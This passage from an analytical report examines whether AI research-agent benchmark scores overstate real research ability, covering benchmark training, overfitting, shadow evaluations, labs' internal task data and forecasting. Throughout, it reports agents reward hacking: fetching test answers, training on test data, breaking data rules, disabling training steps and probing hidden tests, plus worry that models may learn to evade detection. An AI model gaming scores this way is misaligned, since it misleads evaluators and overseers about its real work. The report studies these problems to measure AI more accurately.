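Lyu and colleagues also tested how agents allocate computing power, which the older benchmarks hardly measure. For five tasks about training language models, they replaced two of the three full-size test runs with a compute budget the agent could divide among smaller and larger models. Only GPT-5.4 improved. Opus 4.6 used its budget aggressively and did worse. Five tasks are too few to rank the agents, but the result fits the suspicion that agents are better at improving a given score than at choosing which experiment to run.

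Developers can train for these benchmarks too, and MLExpert's training has already raised its scores on some MLS-Bench tasks.

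## Agents that raise the score without doing the research

Training for a benchmark happens before an agent attempts it, but a score can also rise during the attempt without any improvement in the research. One cause is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the task's author did not intend, such as by exploiting a bug in the scoring software.

The other cause, overfitting to validation data, breaks no rules. An agent that tries many solutions usually compares them on examples it has set aside, called validation data. The highest score is partly luck, as it is when a developer picks the best-scoring version of a model. If 100 solutions are equally good and their validation scores differ only by random noise, the highest score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the solutions' true level.

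### How training could encourage reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on an attempt's score, however the model obtained it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a training task under GRPO, the algorithm described earlier. In seven it works honestly and scores 0.4, and in the eighth it exploits a bug and scores 1. The exploit's advantage is 2.6 and each honest attempt's is −0.4, so the update makes the exploit more likely and the honest work less likely. A benchmark will rarely contain the same bug, but the model might also learn a more general habit, such as looking for weaknesses in the scorer when a task is hard.

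An agent can raise its score without doing the research only if an attempt finds an exploit and the developer's scorer misses it. Giving detected exploits no reward would discourage them, but it might also teach the model to use exploits that are harder to detect.

Some evidence supports the link. Paper Notes' *Reward Hacking Benchmark* summarizes a 2026 paper that tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tools. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model. The comparison is fairly close, but R1-Zero skipped the instruction-following training that DeepSeek-V3 had, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. Exploit rates also rose with the number of linked steps in a task, so they may be higher on research tasks, which tend to have many steps.

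Besides training, the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task may affect how often a model cheats, according to METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026). *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an experiment by another team, led by a researcher named Chen, in which a user kept pressing agents to raise a visible score. Stronger models exploited the scoring more often, and more pressure made them do it sooner. An explicit instruction not to use the public answers mostly stopped the exploitation, so a model's rate of reward hacking may be quite different from one setup to another.

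### Reward hacking on research benchmarks

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts that METR published a blog post in 2025 describing unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench by some models, especially one of OpenAI's. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also cite METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 that year, in which 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks involved reward hacking. METR reported that counting those attempts would have put o3's score well beyond expert performance. Seven extra passes would have added only about four percentage points on a pass-or-fail test, but the effect can be much larger on an open-ended scale like RE-Bench's, where a single exploit can score far above the reference solution.

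Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026), in *DeltaML-Bench*, report much higher rates. Each of the benchmark's 48 tasks gives an agent a published paper with its code and data, and asks it to beat the paper's result. The researchers ran two models from 2025 in two harnesses: Modular, which they adapted from METR's harness for RE-Bench, and their own ARG, which explores many branching solutions. They looked for faked results with automatic checks of the code and files, and had a language model examine the logs. These are the shares of runs they flagged:

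| | Four 6-hour runs per task | Two 12-hour runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Modular | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 in Modular | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Either model in ARG | 0% | 0% |

With 12-hour runs, Claude in Modular had about twice as many flagged runs as runs that beat the published result.

The zeros cover 576 runs, too many for luck to explain, but their cause is unclear. Moukpe and colleagues did not estimate how often their checks were wrong or test which feature of ARG made the difference. The checks treat a missing saved model as a serious violation, so they would flag fewer runs in a harness that reliably saves its models, even if the agents were no more honest. Moukpe and colleagues also belong to the organization that developed ARG.

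Not every shortcut is clearly cheating. Lyu and colleagues removed MLS-Bench's limit on model size for tasks in computer vision and reinforcement learning. Average scores did not consistently rise, but some agents submitted oversized models that beat the best human method. A company that only wanted a better product might be happy with a larger model, but on this benchmark the higher score would wrongly suggest that the agent had found a better method.

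Shortcuts can thus distort the best results while barely affecting the average. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the same when they had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result on a million flights that no agent had seen, using a scale on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. Ten of 312 runs broke the task's rules about which data to use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, which roughly halved the largest improvement over the starting program's 0.7148. The differences between the average scores of the agents and models hardly changed. Reports of the best of several runs, like METR's for RE-Bench, are therefore more vulnerable to reward hacking than averages.

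*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) reports an even larger share of doubtful successes for Meta's research agent AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench. The agent beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 tasks, but a manual review of its code raised concerns about five of those results. In one, the agent had obtained the test answers and got a perfect score, compared with a published best of 0.78. In another, it had trained on test examples.

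The other three cases are less clear. One solution used a model whose developers had probably trained it on the benchmark, and two started from models already specialized in a very similar task, which a sensible engineer might also do. The number of legitimate successes is between six and nine, depending on how strict the reviewer is. The six that passed the review mostly combined several models and adjusted their training, both standard techniques in Kaggle competitions.

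### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In some of Sol's attempts, for example, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

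| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. This is the safest way to avoid crediting a model with work it didn't do, but it can underestimate the model. Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if the exploit had not been available.

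Discarding the attempts would be more neutral if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat mostly when it is stuck. The remaining attempts would then come disproportionately from tasks it found easy, and the estimate would be too high. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a horizon of this length. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

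If cheating counts as success, the estimate measures how long a task the model can get past the scorer by any means. Finding a bug in a test takes some skill, but not the skill that the task's human completion time is meant to represent. That estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. The standard estimate fits this conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that it puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But METR's own tests could not have ruled out a much more capable model, and reward hacking or targeted training could have affected the other scores too. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before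 publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Overfitting on MLE-bench

MLE-bench gives no scores during a run, so an agent has to rely on its own validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use the term "generalization gap" for the difference between results on that data and results on the hidden test data.

In 2025, Toledo and colleagues experimented with an earlier agent, AIRA-dojo, which normally submitted the solution with the best validation score. When the researchers instead picked the solution with the best test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agent had often found a solution good enough for a medal but submitted a different one. Better validation probably couldn't recover all of those medals, because the best test score is partly due to luck.

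On MLE-bench, this error lowers the published score. Medals depend on hidden test data, so an agent misled by its validation scores submits a worse solution and wins fewer medals. The validation score is inflated, and anyone who treated it as the result would overestimate the agent's performance.

In earlier systems, agents often split the data anew for each solution and reported their own scores, so a good score could come from a bug, a lucky split or a false report. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to prevent this in AIRA2. They set aside 10% of the labeled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final submission, and they hid the answers in both from the agent. They kept the same split throughout and had a separate program do all the scoring.

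They tested the change on 30 MLE-bench competitions, using Gemini 3 and eight GPUs. Their measure was the percentage of human competitors that the agent outranked:

| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed, hidden scoring | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| With the agent's own scoring | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate the benefit at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than these averages imply. By either calculation, two more days of search helped only the agent with reliable scores. Choosing submissions by test score would have added only about four more points.

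The AIRA2 paper concludes that earlier agents got worse in long runs because of noisy scoring rather than overfitting in the usual sense. If AIRA2 had been adapting to the quirks of the data that guided its search, solutions chosen on that data should eventually have done worse on the test. Instead, they kept improving, and choosing solutions on a second hidden dataset made little difference.

This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit much to a fixed, hidden set. It is weaker evidence about the earlier agents, because the experiment changed several things at once. Hiding the answers and taking the scoring away from the agent prevents false reports and reduces noise, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each. Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that real overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

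### Why a long search may overfit so little

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers a reason why even hundreds of attempts may cause little overfitting to the validation set. A successful solution is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a batch size. A description that short can encode little about the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

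The argument has a precise form. Suppose the final model depends on the validation data only through a message, and there are M possible messages. For any one message, a large gap between the model's error on the validation data and its true error is unlikely. Adding up these small probabilities limits the chance that any of the M models has a large gap. If errors range from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap is at most

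√( ln(2M / δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of validation examples. Since M is inside a logarithm, even millions of possible messages raise the limit only modestly.

Bertran and colleagues apply this to an agent that learns only whether each new solution beats its best one so far. With 50 attempts, about 14 million patterns of feedback are possible by the seventh improvement. Even so, with 5,000 validation examples, the gap is at most 4.7 percentage points at the seventh improvement, compared with 2.4 at the first. The bounds for all seven improvements hold together with 95% confidence.

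The guarantee is much weaker for written descriptions. If a message can be any 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit with 5,000 examples is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues call this limit loose because real descriptions use a far smaller range of messages, so the argument depends more on their experiments.

A Claude Opus agent developed models for eight datasets, in areas such as image recognition and language modeling. Each time it improved on its best validation score, a second agent summarized the solution in 32 tokens. A third agent tried to reproduce the solution from the summary and the training data, without seeing the validation data or the original code. The third agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Without a summary, it only matched the first agent's initial attempt, so the summaries carried the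 useful information.

The 5% margin is generous. If the original model was 95% accurate, a reproduction with 90.3% accuracy would count as a match, and much smaller differences can decide a Kaggle medal. Two other results are more convincing. The agent's scores on validation data and on unseen data stayed close for all eight datasets, and agents given only yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents given full scores.

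Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the argument fail. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. None of those 38 results could be reproduced from a 128-token summary, while 58 of the other 64 could. Failure to reproduce was therefore a good sign of overfitting, at least when the overfitting was this extreme.

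These findings agree with AIRA2's. In both experiments, agents searched for a long time against fixed validation data they couldn't see, and their results held up on new data. The earlier agent's loss of 9 to 13 points doesn't conflict with either finding, because that agent did its own scoring.

The argument covers only new data of the same kind as the validation data. A short description does not help in a case like the MLS-Bench experiment with a hidden setting, because a simple method can still suit only the settings it was developed on. Bertran and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could have memorized validation data in its original training, and limiting messages would not prevent that. Their test would not catch every exploit either, because a bug can also be described briefly, and another agent facing the same scorer could use that description to exploit it.

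### What a grader can correct

MLE-bench grades agents on data that played no part in their search, which keeps most validation overfitting out of the published score. RE-Bench offers less protection because an agent can run the scorer while it works, and when METR keeps the best of several runs, it picks the run using the same score it reports.

A grader can also correct for exploits it detects. It can mark the attempt as a failure, but that leaves open whether the model could have done the work honestly. Repairing the task and running it again would be more informative. With enough honest attempts at the long tasks, METR would not have had to choose between figures of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours. Readers can seldom make such corrections themselves, because they would need the agents' code and logs.

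Undetected exploits still count toward the score, and a drop in detected cheating does not show that they have become rarer. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly and that OpenAI shared incidents from its own monitoring, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehavior too. If METR saw much less cheating in future models, it would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

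Hidden test data doesn't expose a shortcut that also works on the test. In the flight experiment, runs that broke the rules scored up to 0.8293 on flights that no agent had seen. Some had trained on the answers in their validation data, which also helped them predict the test flights because both sets came from the same year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations only by examining the delivered code.

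Even when an agent follows every rule and no grader would lower its score, much of its gain may not carry over to new data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the agents' programs on flights from the year after the one the agents had worked on. The original scores were correct, but the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

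## Benchmark scores compared with real research work

Research-automation benchmarks give an agent a ready-made problem and a measure of success, which researchers often lack when they start a project. Several groups have tested agents on work closer to a researcher's, and OpenAI and Google have published figures on how agents handle tasks from the companies' own staff. The agents mostly did worse at this work than their benchmark scores suggested. Training for benchmarks could cause such a gap, but so could differences between benchmark tasks and real ones.

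### Questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent had to answer each question in a paper of its own, which an author of the original paper graded as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The answers were unpublished, so the agent could not have memorized them or found them online.

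One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. In each run, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own operation, more money for GPUs, and web access. It worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness.

The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, repairing faulty GPU setups, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Nearly all the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

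The agents failed at deciding what to do next. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. Although it had more than 100 hours left, it then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. An AI reviewer in the harness rejected every draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

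Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It used a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. The failures therefore aren't limited to one harness or one company's model.

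Two papers are a tiny sample, and the grading was not blind. Both graders are coauthors of the evaluation, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, one grader complained that the agent tried a few signals and concluded that none could work, and that criticism does not depend on such doubts.

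A larger gap in the design is that no person worked under the same limits. The original authors spent months on their questions, and a researcher new to the topic might also fail to write a publishable paper in six days. The experiment shows that the agents fell short of the conference's standard, but not how they compare with a person given the same time. RE-Bench is narrow, but it includes that comparison.

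The agents did well at work that benchmarks reward and poorly at choices that no scorer checks, such as when to abandon an approach. Targeted training would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if judgment were harder for language models to learn. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team, says that targeted training might remove the weaknesses. A reliable AI reviewer could supply the rewards for that training. The AI reviewer in the harness agreed with the experts that both papers were bad, but this doesn't show that it can tell good papers from bad ones, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have agreed.

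Unlike shadow evaluations, *ResearchGym* (2026) scores results automatically. Its agents work in real research code, where they have to come up with ideas, test them and improve on a baseline. An agent beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.2% to 32%, and even the upper end would be modest. Since these agents had an automatic scorer, the lack of one can't be the only thing that makes research hard for agents.

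The benchmark dates from February 2026, and newer models may do much better. It also can't show what training contributes. *ResearchGym* explains that only frontier models score above a trivial level on its tasks, which ruled out experiments in training a model on them.

### Money spent on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR compared agents with people by cost, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

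The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

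The agents started from a version that already included 78 records, and each run could cost up to $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. By METR's estimate of human costs, $10,000 of a person's time would produce a gain of about 4%. The models' break-even budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300.

METR stresses that its estimate of $2,500 per 1% gain is shaky. It also puts the cost of the whole human effort at about $250,000, which would pay for about 100 gains of 1%. Those would compound to a speed-up of 2.7 times, but the project achieved about 33 times. Either the early improvements were much cheaper than the recent ones, or one of the estimates is far off. If a 1% gain costs a person half as much as METR thinks, the agents' break-even budgets would be lower still.

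The speedrun is valuable because it closely resembles a benchmark, with a clear goal, a timed measure of success, and a public history of past improvements. Developers can easily train on it, and at least one published training method includes it. Any such practice should have helped the agents, but they gained very little.

The difference in starting code probably explains much of this. Opus 4.6 started with unoptimized code when it achieved its 30-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test, whereas the newer Opus 4.8 started here with code that specialists had been refining for two years.

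The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of their ideas could go into the project but described most as small adjustments to settings. METR has not published results for newer models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do better. It also did not test people working with agents, which is how companies normally use them.

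### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The most detailed figures on agents at work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success means that the agent finished without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

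The rates vary widely with the type of work. This table combines figures from OpenAI with two more, for technical questions and for building environments, from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
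| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The lowest rate is for a kind of programming, even though developers have trained models heavily on programming. The rate may be low because the code belongs to a large private system that the model never saw in training. The lack of a scorer is a poor explanation, since a programmer can usually test such code.

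Part of the rise from March to October may come from changes in which tasks OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over, a caveat that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) attributes to the company itself. Suppose researchers delegated only two types of work, monitoring runs and writing code to run models, and the success rates in the table stayed the same. If monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

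The bias could also go the other way. As agents improve, researchers may give them vaguer and harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

Success rates also depend on how success is defined. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's first report on the subject, in September, excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success charts. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed human intervention. OpenAI updated its methods in November, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to fix.

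Even agents that often fail can be useful. OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked how much of their team's staff they would give up, the median was 40%. A researcher who runs several agents at once can discard failed attempts and keep the good ones. This may explain how success rates can be low even though METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

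Agents have so far contributed little to choosing the research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning between January and August. The company's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. These accounts are a few people's recollections, but they concern a part of research that the benchmarks barely cover.

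Google published a similar chart of success by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR tried to bring its own tests closer to this kind of work. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer. It found that time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, slightly faster than earlier estimates of about four months.

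Models did worse on tasks where feedback is slow or unclear. In one task, they designed new tests of AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

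Judgment is improving too. METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This rating seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless METR's bar is lower than usefulness. The rating also doesn't translate naturally into a task length, so nobody can say whether judgment is doubling more slowly than coding ability. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

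Developers have used reinforcement learning mainly in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. METR's comparison doesn't show whether this training caused the weaker results on judgment tasks, because METR compared different kinds of task, not models with and without the training. Designing a useful test of an AI system might be harder to learn however a developer trains the model.

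### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. These multiples imply benchmark horizons of about 6.2 hours for Google's models and, if the OpenAI multiple uses his adjusted 16 minutes, about 8.8 hours for OpenAI's.

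Naam inferred those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. An error of five points in a model's index would therefore double or halve the multiple. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine minutes, so the gap is large even without the extrapolation.

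Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to account for failures that the models didn't cause, since researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. The adjustment makes his comparison more favorable to the benchmarks than OpenAI's raw data would. He says that uncertainty about the adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions.

The larger problem is how to measure a task's length. METR times people who are generally skilled but may never have seen the code, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might finish METR's tasks up to ten times as fast. Dividing his multiples by ten would reduce them to 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings. Ten is an upper limit, but familiarity could account for most of the gap.

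The choice of 80% success also matters. METR's curve, in which success falls steadily as tasks get longer, can also be applied to OpenAI's October figures. If 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, the curve gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since he adjusted the data and this calculation uses unadjusted data.

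OpenAI's 50% horizon is thus about eight times its 80% horizon, while the ratio in METR's tests was about five. If METR's ratio still holds, Naam's 8.8 hours at 80% corresponds to about 44 hours at 50%. The gap between Naam's and OpenAI's horizons would then be about 20-fold at 50%, compared with 33-fold at 80%. Neither gap is more correct, but a forecaster who quotes one should also give the success rate.

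### Rival explanations

Benchmark-specific gain alone is unlikely to account for a 33-fold gap. At five index points per doubling of the inferred horizon, training would have had to raise the score by about 25 points without improving research skill. Epoch AI puts the frontier's rise since late 2024 at about 14 points a year, so 25 points is nearly two years of progress. That would leave little real improvement to explain why success on OpenAI's own tasks doubled in seven months, unless changes in delegation explain nearly all of that doubling. A smaller effect is still quite possible, and ten points of benchmark-specific gain would quadruple the inferred horizon.

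Apart from training for the benchmarks, the most obvious explanation for a gap between scores and real work is automatic checking. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks all have automatic scorers, which tends to make them less open-ended. They involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely punish a single mistake. An agent could be good at such tasks without any special training for them and still struggle in a company.

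Missing context affects even work that is easy to check. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and require dealing with people, and that the goal may change along the way. An agent has only the context someone wrote down and gave it, so it may not know why a team abandoned an earlier approach or which colleague to ask, as an employee would. Better records and tools might reduce this disadvantage without any change to the model.

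Even if an agent is equally good at benchmark tasks and real research work, its measured results can differ because the human reference times differ. Suppose a task takes an insider one hour and an outsider ten. A benchmark that times outsiders would count an agent's success as a ten-hour result, while the company would count it as a one-hour result. Witkin also criticizes METR for relying on a small and biased sample of people. In addition, a benchmark's tasks stay fixed, while the tasks a company delegates change with what its researchers think agents can do.

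Here is how far each alternative to training could account for the agents' weaker results:

| Comparison | No automatic scorer | Missing context | Human times or costs | Choice of tasks to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | yes | partly | no | no |
| ResearchGym | no | partly | no | no |
| NanoGPT speedrun | no | little | yes | no |
| OpenAI's and Google's tasks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
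| METR's judgment tasks | yes | partly | no | no |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training. The speedrun comes closest to ruling out other explanations, but METR had no versions of the models trained without similar tasks. Shadow evaluations use fresh questions, so models can't rely on memorized answers. But those questions also require a different kind of work, so the results don't show how much of a model's benchmark score came from practice.

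OpenAI could run a much better test by giving the same past research tasks, with their original instructions and files, to versions of a model from before and after training on research environments. The monthly success rates can't replace this test because the models and the choice of tasks changed at the same time, and the harness may have changed too.

### Whether the gap is widening

Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check. Applying METR's curve to both months gives these horizons:

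| | March | October | Growth | Growth at one doubling per 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 3.8 times |

On these numbers, the gap widened about threefold at 80% success but only by about half at 50%. The internal 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, fairly close to METR's pace. Naam's claim is right in direction at both levels, but it is strong mainly because it uses the 80% level.

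The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they require extending the curve from data on tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes. A few impossible tasks can also distort them badly. If 15% of the tasks that researchers assign are impossible at any length, an agent needs to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Leaving out that 15% would raise October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34, and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3.5. If the share were 20%, no agent could exceed 80% even on the shortest tasks, and the 80% horizon would stay near zero however much the models improved.

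Changes in delegation could produce or hide a difference of the size seen at 50%. The other comparisons can't show whether the gap is widening, since Google's data cover one period and nobody has repeated the shadow evaluations or the speedrun study with newer models. Benchmark scores have probably moved somewhat further ahead of autonomous work at OpenAI in 2026, but the evidence for a large or accelerating divergence is weak. Even a clearly widening gap would not show that training for benchmarks caused it, because agents could also be improving faster at self-contained tasks than at work that depends on a company's private systems.

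## What inflated scores do to trend extrapolations

To predict when AI systems will reach some level of ability, forecasters often extend a line through past scores. If the current time horizon is H, the target is T and the horizon doubles every D months, the target is

D · log₂(T / H)

months away. Benchmark-specific gain can distort both the starting point H and the doubling time D, and an error in D does more harm the further ahead the forecaster looks.

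### An invented example

Suppose a model's true horizon, meaning the one it would have without benchmark-specific gain, doubles every six months. Training for the benchmark multiplies that horizon by an inflation factor, which doubles every 12 months as developers train on more and more similar tasks. Over a year the true horizon doubles twice and the inflation factor once, so the measured horizon doubles three times, or once every four months. In general,

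1 / D(measured) = 1 / D(true) + 1 / D(inflation)

The measured horizon is now 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That takes 3.4 doublings, so the measured trend puts it 13.5 months away. But if the inflation factor is already four, the true horizon is only 4 hours, and reaching 167 hours will take 5.4 doublings of six months each, or 32 months.

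The forecaster won't discover the mistake by waiting. After 13.5 months the benchmark will show the predicted 167 hours, while the true horizon will be about 19 hours.

Constant inflation does less harm. If the factor had been four all along, the measured doubling time would be the correct six months, and the forecast would be 12 months too early for any target. With growing inflation, the error is 19 months for a target of 167 hours and 26 months for a target of 2,000 hours, about a year of work:

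| Target | Forecast with growing inflation | Forecast with constant inflation | True wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 13.5 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| 2,000 hours | 28 months | 42 months | 54 months |

The trend also bends when inflation starts growing faster or slower. If developers had begun training for the benchmark only a year ago, the measured doubling time would have fallen from six months to four, and progress would seem to have become 1.5 times as fast. Once they stopped increasing the training, the doubling time would return to six months, and a forecaster would report a slowdown even though skill had grown steadily throughout.

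Defenders of METR's chart often argue that its errors are constant. In METR's version of the argument, which Witkin quotes, the trend would still point to agents doing weeks of work within a decade even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. A constant factor of ten equals 3.3 doublings, which would delay the forecast by about two years at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months.

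Witkin replies that the errors are not constant. He could confirm 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of those 35, eleven consist of tasks with public solutions, and ten more of tasks that are public without their solutions. Uneven contamination makes the results harder to interpret, as he argues, but it doesn't necessarily change the slope. If every model had seen the same solutions and gained equally from them, the slope would stay the same. It would change if later models benefited more, or if the contaminated tasks were mostly of a length that only later models can manage, but Witkin doesn't show that either is the case.

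His argument about human times challenges the slope more directly. METR's engineers fixed problems in their own code 5 to 18 times as fast as the people METR had hired to time its tasks. If expertise saves a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, the measured trend is too steep. A rise from one minute to 16 hours is 9.9 doublings. If an expert also needs one minute for the shortest task but only 1.6 hours for the longest, the rise is 6.6 doublings, and the doubling time becomes 50% longer. This error would distort a forecast in the same way as growing inflation, though it has nothing to do with how developers train their models.

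Random error is easier to deal with than inflation. A January note from METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over 20, and its author has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. If horizons double every four months, that difference shifts a forecast by about three and a half months. Lee warned in April that noise of this size could account for the apparent acceleration of early 2026. Testing more models on more tasks would reduce the noise but wouldn't remove inflation that all the models share.

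### What published forecasts allow for

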